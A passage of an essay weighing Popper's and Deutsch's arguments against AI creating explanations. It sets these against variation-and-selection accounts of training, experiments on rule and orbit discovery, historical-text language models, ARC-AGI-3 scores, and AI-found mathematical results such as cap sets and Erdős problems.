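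Miller's case against Gillies relies on distinguishing inferences, which follow rules, from guesses, which do not. He holds that all non-deductive reasoning is either plain guesswork or the application of a procedure that somebody has *guessed* will suit the task. On this view, Quinlan's ID3 follows rules from beginning to end, but somebody had to guess that those rules would suit the task. ID3 assumes that the best first question is the one that removes the most uncertainty by itself, and this assumption does not suit all data. If a disease strikes people who have exactly one of two genes, asking about either gene alone may remove no uncertainty, and ID3 would then rate those genes no higher than irrelevant features.

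So Gillies has not found a rule of induction that works everywhere, and Miller can still deny that one exists. But a single guessed procedure can produce thousands of general hypotheses that nobody had guessed.

### Campbell's variation and selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that all increases in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention". In one of his examples, a paramecium, a single-celled organism, meets an obstacle and tries one direction after another until it finds one that is not blocked. It then keeps to that direction until something blocks it again. This involves no reproduction or inheritance, but Campbell considered it the same kind of process as biological evolution. Popper strongly endorsed the theory.

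Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, apply a version of it to AI, which they set out in five steps:

1. Start with a problem.
2. Conjecture one or more solutions.
3. Measure how well they solve it.
4. Over time, keep the better ones.
5. Return to step 2 until the problem is solved well enough or an optimum is reached.

They find this pattern in route-finding, chess programs and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. They also find it in ID3, because the program tries each possible question and keeps the best one. Their disagreement with Gillies is therefore about what to call ID3's procedure, since both sides agree on what the program does.

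Nielson and Elton also distinguish two kinds of induction. Popper attacked Baconian induction, and they agree with him that it does not exist. Statistical induction, which does exist, estimates from a sample how common something is. It offers no justification and produces useful rules of thumb rather than explanations. It is also parochial. Even a perfectly random sample of Europe's swans in the sixteenth century would have been all white, because the black ones were in Australia.

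The word "induction" is ambiguous in the argument about AI. Premise 1 is about Baconian induction, while the first half of premise 2 is plausible only if it is about statistical induction. Popper's arguments against Baconian induction do not show that statistical induction must fail, or that it can never help to produce an explanation.

### A single parameter

A very small example makes it easiest to judge whether gradient descent is variation and selection. Suppose a program has one parameter, *w*, and is trained to minimise the error (w − 3)². The slope of the error is 2(w − 3). At each step, the program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from *w*.

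| w | Error | Slope | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −6 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 | 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 |
| 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 | 1.08 + 0.384 = 1.464 |

Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so after twenty steps *w* is about 2.97.

An ordinary trial-and-error search might try 0.5 and −0.5, find errors of 6.25 and 12.25, and keep 0.5. Gradient descent calculates that *w* should increase, so it never tries the wrong direction. It also doesn't check whether a step reduced the error. With a step size of 1.1, the first step leads to 6.6, where the error is 12.96 instead of 9. The next step leads to −1.32, where the error is larger still. Nielson and Elton's fourth step allows a search to accept a worse candidate occasionally, but the search must at least tend to keep better ones. Plain gradient descent doesn't compare its new candidate with the old one.

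One point in their favour is that the slope replaces many trials. Someone who knew no calculus could try 0.01 and −0.01, find errors of 8.9401 and 9.0601, and work out the same slope of −6 from the difference. For a network with a billion parameters, this would take two billion trials per step. Calculus gives the same information with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

The answer then depends on what Campbell meant by "blind". Nielson and Elton take the word to cover random changes, a systematic sweep through every possibility and a search guided by rules of thumb, and they drop it because it misleads people. Nielson wrote in 2023 that many scholars misread Campbell as excluding "sighted" variation and then object that people often make sighted guesses. But Campbell's own definition in 1960 was stricter than Nielson's. Campbell wrote that a blind trial does not use the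 direction of the previous trial's error to correct it, and that where a process appears to do so, a blind search must be going on at another level. A gradient step uses little besides the direction of the error, so it is not blind by this standard.

Trial and error also occurs at other levels. Training normally starts from random parameters, and engineers try one step size or network design after another and keep what works. Nielson and Elton therefore describe deep learning as one evolutionary process nested inside another. They also cite the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that much of training is finding a good smaller network among the random connections of the original one. In a related experiment, researchers got good performance by picking out such a subnetwork and leaving every parameter at its random value. This is close to what Campbell described, since the variants existed before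 anyone knew which would be useful.

An engineer who chooses a step size of 0.1 has not guessed that the best value of *w* is 3, though a sceptic might still credit the engineers with whatever their own trials contributed.

Machine learning doesn't always need variation either. In the example, setting the slope to zero and solving for *w* gives 3 directly. Nielson and Elton raise the same difficulty for Campbell with linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A program can find the line by gradient descent or by solving the normal equations, and people often choose gradient descent only because the equations are too hard to solve for large problems. It would be odd to say that the line is new knowledge when gradient descent finds it but not when algebra does. Nielson and Elton concede that Campbell may have been wrong to think that variation and selection are the only source of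 knowledge.

### Falsification by average error

In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) compare training with the way scientists reject theories. They treat a network with particular parameters as a prediction rule, or a large set of universal statements of the form "anything with these features is a cat". Training rejects one rule in favour of another with a lower average error. A single mistake does not refute a rule, but they rely on Imre Lakatos's revision of Popper, in which scientists reject a theory only once they have a better one, and can do so without disproving it.

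Popper also advised scientists to replace a refuted theory with the simplest one that fits the evidence. Buchholz and Raidl see a counterpart in "implicit regularisation", the tendency of training to arrive at small parameter values even when the error function doesn't penalise large ones. Suppose the error is (a + b − 2)². Infinitely many pairs reduce it to zero, including 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. If *a* and *b* both start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and ends at 1 and 1, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. A similar tendency may help explain why large networks generalise well.

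The parallel with Popper is loose here. He valued simple theories because they rule out more, but every rule that a given network can represent assigns one label to each input, so each rules out as much as any other, whatever the size of its parameters.

Another of Hartmann's objections to Gillies applies to the idea of rejection. If 30 of the first 100 patients respond to a drug, a doctor might put the response rate at 0.3. If 50 of the next 100 respond, she will change it to 0.4. Gillies would say she had tested a conjecture and replaced it, whereas Hartmann says she only updated a value. The step from 0.6 to 1.08 looks more like an update, because the error at 0.6 determines the new value, and the program does not first reject 0.6 and then search for something better.

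### Masrani's objections

Masrani is as committed to Popper as Nielson is, but he thinks the five-step scheme fits everything. Nielson and Elton had offered naive Bayes, a simple classification method, as a counterexample. In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Masrani shows that the scheme fits it. A naive Bayes spam filter uses word frequencies to score the labels "spam" and "not spam", and returns the label with the higher score. One can call the email the problem, the labels the conjectures and the scores their test. He adds that Nielson and Elton define knowledge creation as the improvement of variants, so their claim that such algorithms create knowledge is true by definition.

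Elton accepted all of this and called their framework too "meta" to produce anything interesting yet. Nielson replied that he had been testing Campbell's theory against possible counterexamples and thought the apparent conflict between Popper and machine learning was merely verbal.

Masrani himself classifies machine learning as inductive and denies that purely inductive methods can produce knowledge. His most useful objection is that the first step of the scheme, "Start with a problem", is too vague to program, though it is good advice for people, who can already recognise new problems. In both the spam filter and the example with *w*, somebody has supplied the problem and the measure of success before the program starts.

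### Reinforcement learning and what remains of the argument

Reinforcement learning fits Campbell's description much better than the example with *w* does. Suppose a language model makes twenty attempts at a mathematical problem, choosing its words partly at random. Nine times out of ten it takes an approach that looks promising but fails, and one time in ten it takes one that works. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A verifier picks out the successes, and training makes the approach that worked more probable. The change to the parameters is a calculated step, as before, but the model made its attempts before anything showed which of them would succeed. The guessing is even easier to see in program search guided by language models, where a model proposes changes to a piece of code and a verifier selects among the results.

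Earlier training makes some attempts more likely than others, as education does for people. It also limits what the model can discover. If the right approach has a one-in-a-million chance at each attempt, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a thousand attempts will all miss it, in which case training has no success to reinforce.

If training a network is trial and error, the impossibility of induction cannot prevent it from producing an AGI. Nielson and Elton say that narrow AI and AGI are both forms of variation and selection, so on their view something else must distinguish them.

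Defenders of the claim could reply that training varies the wrong things, since gradient descent changes a network's parameters and Popper held that science progresses by changing theories. But reinforcement learning also varies the texts that a model writes, and a text can state a theory. Defenders would therefore have to argue that good new explanations are too rare among those texts for anyone to find them by testing.

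They could also object that the program does not set its own test. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument, so a program trained only to maximise its score gains nothing by producing the sound argument instead. A scientist, by contrast, can decide that the experiment was badly designed or that the question was confused. Masrani's point about recognising problems is strongest here. To make it an argument against training, defenders would have to show that a program trained on problems other people chose cannot learn to find fault with a problem or propose a better one.

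## Experiments on whether trained models find explanations

According to Premise 4, training cannot produce a mind that creates explanations. No single experiment can test such a broad claim, but experimenters can test a narrower version. They choose a world whose rules they know, train a network on data from it, and check whether the network has found the rules or has only learned to predict well.

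### Guessing rules in Odeen

In *Explanatory Learning* (2022), Norelli, Mariani and colleagues built a system on Popper's scheme and tested it in Odeen, an artificial world based on the board game Zendo. Each object in Odeen is a row of six places. Each place is either empty or holds a red or blue shape, which can be a square, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down. That makes seven options per place and 7⁶, or 117,649, possible rows. Each game has a secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", that each row either obeys or breaks. A small grammar generates about 25,000 rules.

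The networks were trained on 1,438 games. For each game, they received the rule in words, with no explanation of what the words meant, and 1,000 rows marked as obeying or breaking the rule. They were then tested on 1,132 games with new rules. In each test game, they received 32 marked rows, which were enough to single out one rule, and had to mark 1,176 others.

The Popperian system has two networks. One takes the 32 marked rows and generates a rule in words. The other takes a rule and a row and predicts whether the row obeys the rule. In each test game, the system generates 300 candidate rules, keeps the one that agrees best with the 32 rows, and uses it to mark the remaining rows. Norelli and colleagues followed Deutsch in wanting each conjecture to be kept or rejected whole, never adjusted to fit the data.

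They compared this system with two single networks of similar size that produced an answer directly from the marked rows. One of the two also learned to print a rule. A system counted as finding a rule if its marks were closer to the true rule's marks than to the marks of any other rule in the grammar.

| System | Rules found | Rows marked correctly | Printed rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes rules and tests them | 77.7% | 98.0% | 73.7% |
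| Marks rows and prints a rule | 22.5% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| Marks rows only | 15.6% | 89.8% | none printed |

The single networks marked about 90% of rows correctly but missed the rule in most games. As Deutsch would expect, accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the rule behind the data.

The test also included 72 rules containing the phrase "exactly two", which Norelli and colleagues had kept out of the training data, although the data did include "exactly one" and "at least two". The Popperian system found 40 per cent of these rules, while the other two systems found 4 per cent and none. The Popperian system was recombining words it already had, which a defender of premise 4 could object to, but most scientific hypotheses also recombine existing words.

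The comparison was not quite even, because the Popperian system made 300 attempts at each game and the other systems made one. The result also doesn't count against training, since gradient descent trained both halves of the winning system. The experimenters wrote the loop that generates and tests proposals by hand. A computer could also have solved every game by trying all 24,794 rules in turn. The trained network shortened the search by placing more than 60 per cent of the correct rules among its first 50 proposals. It needed enough training data to do this. With 500 training games and 100 marked rows in each, the system found only 10.9 per cent of the rules.

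An Odeen rule also specifies which rows belong together but not why, so it is an explanation only in a weak sense. The system did not look for its own evidence, as Norelli and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a fuller model of discovery would let the player choose which rows to ask about.

The division of labour in Odeen has since become common, for example in program search guided by language models. A language model has the advantage of starting with a language that can express almost any hypothesis, whereas the Odeen networks had to learn a tiny language from scratch.

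### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also explains tides and falling stones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

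They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned the positions into tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. It predicted very well. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

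To test what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe. It is based on the idea, taken from the no-free-lunch theorem, that a learner's assumptions show in how it generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine a planet's later motion. The experimenters created 100 small datasets in which each output was a simple function of these quantities, trained the network further on each one separately, and examined its outputs for new orbits. A network that had learned to use these quantities would give similar outputs for planets in similar states. This network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

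They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force itself, using 9,000 systems with one star and one planet. To see what law its predictions followed, they ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas:

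| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these do not include the distance. The search method could find the right answer, because it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when run on the predictions of a simple program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

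The table shows that the network's predictions of force did not follow Newton's law, or any other single law that the search could find. The formulas are not evidence of laws that the network had learned, because the search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and it returns its best candidate even when no short formula fits.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had kept the information needed to choose legal moves but lost some of the rest. The earlier training still helped with another task. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves could tell which player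 had more tiles 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for one that learned this task from scratch.

### Whether language models did better

Three language models of 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave mostly poor answers when Vafa and colleagues asked them to predict the forces on a planet. The models should have had an advantage over a network trained only on orbits, because Newton's law appears many times in their training data. They were given the planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and were asked for the other 440 forces. The prompt identified the coordinates as those of a planet orbiting the sun, but labelled the forces only as "outcomes".

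The puzzle has a simple solution. The masses do not change along one orbit, so the force times the squared distance from the sun is constant. In the sample prompt, one known outcome is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01), where the squared distance is 728.26, so the product is 0.0212. At another known point, the outcome is 2.9093 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance is 728.21, which again gives 0.0212. These two points are too close together to test the idea properly, but ten points scattered along the orbit would be enough. Anyone who guessed that the outcomes might be forces could then calculate the rest by dividing the constant by each squared distance.

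The models evidently had trouble turning a law they could recite into a hypothesis about unlabelled numbers, a weakness that critical rationalists would predict. But the experiment used one style of prompt and five solar systems, and it required the models to calculate hundreds of values in one answer, so some of the errors may have come from arithmetic. It provides little evidence about later models, or about models that can run code.

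### How later experimenters got the force out

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. A network starts with a random vector for each token, so at first it treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, and a circular orbit appeared inside the trained network as four blurred clouds of points. That representation is too distorted to give accurate distances, which are needed to calculate an inverse-square force.

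Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network robust to its own errors. It then predicted orbits better than a network that used tokens, but it had learned Kepler's ellipses. When the network was given the last hundred positions, the experimenters could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9).

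The last change limited the network's input to two positions, the current one and the previous one. The fit for the force rose to about 0.999, while the fit for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

A calculation with the values Liu and colleagues used shows why this works. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2 and units in which gravity at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without any force, it would repeat its last step and arrive at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it 0.040 toward the sun, to (0.980, 0.199). That shift is the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step, or 1 × 0.04. At twice the distance, it would be a quarter as large. A network that sees two positions has to predict this shift, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the force. With a hundred positions, it can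 instead fit an ellipse and extend it.

A critical rationalist could also use this result. Liu and colleagues limited the history given to the network because they knew that Newton's equations need only two positions. If they had kept the network that predicted best, they would have kept the Keplerian one, because longer histories gave smaller errors. Training for prediction rewards an explanation only when it predicts better than the alternatives available to the network. On the other hand, the limit builds in only the assumption that the near future depends on the recent past. The network found the inverse-square relationship itself.

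The success was also narrow. Every orbit in the dataset had the same sun, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. The network also did not produce a law. The experimenters found the force by looking for it, which they could do only because they already knew Newton's theory.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, drew a different conclusion from the same failure. They suspected that the original network had contained the physics and that the further training in Vafa and colleagues' test had destroyed it. They repeated the orbit experiment, kept the network's parameters fixed, and fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training of the whole network,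 the correlation was 0.05. A linear formula fitted to the raw positions gave 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for a good part of the 0.91 correlation.

Their explanation is that the data for the further training contained only stars of one mass, so the network did not need its information about speed and distance and dropped it. This fits Vafa and colleagues' test on our own solar system, which has one star. It fits less well with the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the 9,000 systems those formulas came from had stars of many different masses.

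Symbolic regression on the fixed network's readings produced an inverse-square term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. This is much closer to Newton's law than any of the five formulas in the table, but it is still not the same, because Newton's law multiplies the inverse square by the masses. The readings were also off by about a quarter on average.

The two teams measured different things. Internò and colleagues showed that information about the force is present in the network. Vafa and colleagues had already objected to this kind of evidence, because a network may contain readable information that it never uses. They tested whether the network uses Newton's concepts when it has to learn something new. Their test is more relevant to the question of explanation, since Newton's law is valuable for what people can do with it beyond predicting orbits. But the test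 changes the network, so it may underestimate what was there before.

Elton predicted in *Applying Deutsch’s concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* that some kinds of extrapolation would "always be out of reach" to deep learning. The orbit experiments neither confirm nor refute this. They do show that it is unsafe to infer a permanent limit on deep learning from one network, because writing the coordinates differently and shortening the memory were enough to change what another network learned.

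### Models that have read only old books

Orbits are also a limited test because everyone involved already knows the answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder one: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? Success would be difficult to dismiss as remixing, because the theory would not be in the data. The data would contain ingredients of the theory, but Einstein had to start from the same ones: the geometry of curved spaces, the mismatch between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory, and his own published idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

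Several groups have begun to build such models. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the largest is talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Its output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

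The project's own report repeats Hassabis's question, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in his summary, and treats invention beyond the cut-off date as a subject for research. The results in *Introducing talkie* are more modest. The researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The models did far worse than models trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Even a few correct programs are of some interest, since the training text contained no description of a digital computer, but writing a short program after seeing several others is far short of inventing the computer.

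Another project, GPT-1900, focuses on physics. Its model learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its maker then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about why classical physics could not explain certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later version scored higher.

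Explaining why an old theory fails is only the first half of what Max Planck and Einstein did, and GPT-1900 had help even with that half. A physicist in 1900 had many unexplained observations and no way of knowing which would overturn physics. The experimenter chose these few observations because later physicists had learned that they did. Masrani's complaint that "start with a problem" is the hard part therefore applies fully to this test.

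None of these projects is known to have produced general relativity, quantum theory or any other major discovery made after its cut-off date. This is weak evidence for premise 4, because the models are small by current standards and were trained on far less text than the leading ones. A model that cannot do the work of an average physicist of 1911 could not be expected to do Einstein's. The builders cannot easily train them on much more, because the supply of old text is limited.

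They also have to keep later knowledge out. A scanned book from 1890 may have a preface from 1950, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. The training data for the standard GPT-1900 model included some text from after 1900, so its maker trained another model on a cleaner collection, as described in the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) treats such leakage as one of the main difficulties in building TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on English text written before 1913. Leakage can also happen after the main training, when engineers use examples written by modern people or models to teach a model to answer questions. One sentence about curved space-time in the training text could spoil Hassabis's test, so any claim of success would depend on a thorough search of that text.

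### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

In the tests described so far, the experimenters decided what evidence the system would see. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the evidence depends largely on the system's own actions. The player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of the games. The best AI system at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

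Later scores soon weakened any support that figure gave premise 4. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and in September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The same model produced both scores on the same day, and they differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A harness passes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves, and controls how much of the earlier play remains in the text the model works from. To compare models, the foundation uses scores from its standard harness, which is neutral between companies and gave 62.7 per cent here. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management features, which handle the record of a long session as it grows.

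A comparison between Astra and a rival should use the standard harness for both, but Premise 4 is about what a trained system can do at all, so the higher score is the relevant one here. A scientist also does better with a notebook, and we still credit her with the discoveries. A defender of the premise could answer that the people who designed the features contributed part of the solution. That would be a good answer only if the features had been built around these games, rather than as a general way of keeping notes.

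Good scores on these games count against the view that trained systems only reproduce what is in their data, because a player must find out each game's rules while playing. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, which would help it anticipate the sorts of rules it might meet. In Popper's terms, this would give it a point of view from which to start guessing. People also have such a point of view, from years of playing other games.

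The scores measure how well a system plays, which is not evidence of explanation in Deutsch's full sense. A system could play well using rules of thumb, without a correct account of the game, just as the orbit network predicted orbits without Newton's law. An experimenter could check for this by asking the system to state the rules, then changing one and seeing whether the system works out the consequences. Even a perfect result would apply only to a world designed for an ordinary person to understand fairly quickly. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

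A designer who builds a game or simulates an orbit already knows the explanation that the system is supposed to find. Premise 4 is about explanations that nobody has found yet, and testing a system on those requires giving it open research problems.

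## Mathematical and scientific results produced by AI systems

When an AI system solves an open problem, its answer cannot simply be copied from its training data. How much this counts against premise 4 depends on who chose the problem, where the ideas came from and what eliminated the bad ones. It also depends on who has checked the result, and whether the result explains anything or only settles a question.

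### Programs that a verifier scores

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, paired a language model with a verifier. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are built from strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, at every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find a large one. There are nine two-digit strings, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of the largest possible size. Adding 02 would complete a line with 00 and 01. There are 6,561 eight-digit strings, and no computer could try every combination of them.

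The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the strings in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They left the function that assigns the priorities for the language model to write. One cycle works like this:

1. FunSearch takes earlier versions of the function that scored well and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. The program builds a cap set with the new version, and the size of the set is the score.
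4. FunSearch discards versions that fail to run and stores the others with their scores.

If every string has the same priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it ends up with all the strings that contain no 2. For eight digits, there are 2⁸, or 256, of these. After many cycles, FunSearch had a function that produced a cap set of 512 strings. The previous record was 496.

People chose this problem and defined the score, but the score contained no information about how to build a set of 512. That knowledge came from the model's proposals and the selection among them, a process that Campbell called variation and selection. Anyone with a computer can check the result almost instantly, because each of the 130,816 pairs of strings has only one third string that would complete a line. The result does not explain why a set of 512 is possible, but it came as a readable program, which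 is more useful to a mathematician than a list of strings.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, applies the same loop to longer programs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list it among systems whose tasks a program can score. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. The new method can be checked with algebra alone, but the formulas again provide no explanation of why it works.

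### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof, which is harder to score than the size of a set. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager wrongly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of Erdős's problems, did not know about. A few months later, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported genuine solutions, but also described a database of attempts in which only one or two per cent had succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

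In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the unsolved problems on his site. He picked those he thought most interesting and difficult, and whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The research organisation Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The models had no internet access or human guidance, but could consult an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

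A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, often with more money, and these brought its total to five:

| Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all subsets of a set of *n* whole numbers have different sums, must its largest member be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
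| Can a graph need infinitely many colours if all its finite parts are as close as one likes to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Must the sums of pairs from *n* whole numbers have many more than log *n* different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Does a graph with enough lines contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Does every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occur for some two-colourable graph that a larger graph must avoid? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

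According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), these attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Most of the problems Astra failed to solve were attempted two to five times.

Astra's successes are hard to attribute to memory, because nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems when Epoch AI chose them. Astra also sometimes used different arguments when it solved a problem more than once. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs about prime factors include three distinct arguments. The number of solved problems has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which includes solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them through proofs that OpenAI had released that month.

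### What a proof has to do with explanation

A proof is a chain of deductions. Despite its name, "mathematical induction", a common method for proving something about all whole numbers, is also deductive. Premise 1 is that nobody derives general theories from observations, and a mathematical proof does not derive its conclusion from observations. So even if Astra solved all 68 problems, that would not count against Popper's view of induction.

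Lean can check whether a step in a proof follows from earlier ones, but not which step is worth trying, and there are far too many to try them all. Finding a proof therefore requires guessing a useful construction or an intermediate claim. If the guess is new and shows why the result holds, it looks like the explanatory knowledge that premise 3 is about.

The fourth question in the table is a good example because its solution is short. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with *n* dots and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with *k* dots, provided *n* is at least *k*. For trees with four dots, the condition is more than *n* lines. Two separate triangles have six dots and six lines but contain no such tree, because each triangle has only three dots. A seventh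 line joining the triangles creates both kinds of four-dot tree, a chain of four dots and a dot joined to three others.

Astra's proof begins by putting the dots in every possible order and counting, for each order, how many dots are joined to the first one. Suppose the graph has *m* lines. Each dot comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, and since every line has two ends, the lines meeting at all the dots add up to 2m. The total count is therefore 2m(n − 1)!. The harder part of the proof shows that if some tree with *k* dots is missing from the graph, this total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives

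m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

so a graph with more lines than this must contain the tree.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". A reader who follows it can also see where the number in the conjecture comes from. By contrast, the first proof of the four-colour theorem, in 1976, relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that they still did not know why the theorem was true.

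Defenders of the claim can reply that counting over all orderings is a familiar technique, so Astra only recombined what it had learned. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaging. But this is also true of human solutions. If recombining known techniques never creates an explanation, most published mathematics contains no new explanations.

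Defenders might also say that Deutsch means accounts of the physical world, but premise 3 would then cover only part of what human intelligence does. They would do better to argue that a particular proof explains too little, and they could cite the disproof of the first conjecture in the table. Astra built suitable sets from a sequence of matrices, and Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. In that case a person supplied some of the understanding after the program had produced a correct answer.

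Deutsch holds that explaining is all or nothing, so admitting even one exception would be a problem for his view. If the proof about trees is a new explanation, he must either count Astra as a person or accept that explaining can come in degrees. Accepting degrees seems more plausible than concluding that a proof about graphs makes its producer a person. He can avoid the choice by denying that the proof is a new explanation, but then he needs a standard that excludes it and still includes similar work by mathematicians.

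### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a far more famous problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time, with speeds growing without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that such a breakdown can happen.

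In the flow that OpenAI's system described, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while the total energy stays finite. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass times the square of speed. If the fluid's speed doubles while the region it occupies shrinks to half its width in every direction, the square of the speed rises fourfold but the volume falls to an eighth, so the energy in the region halves.

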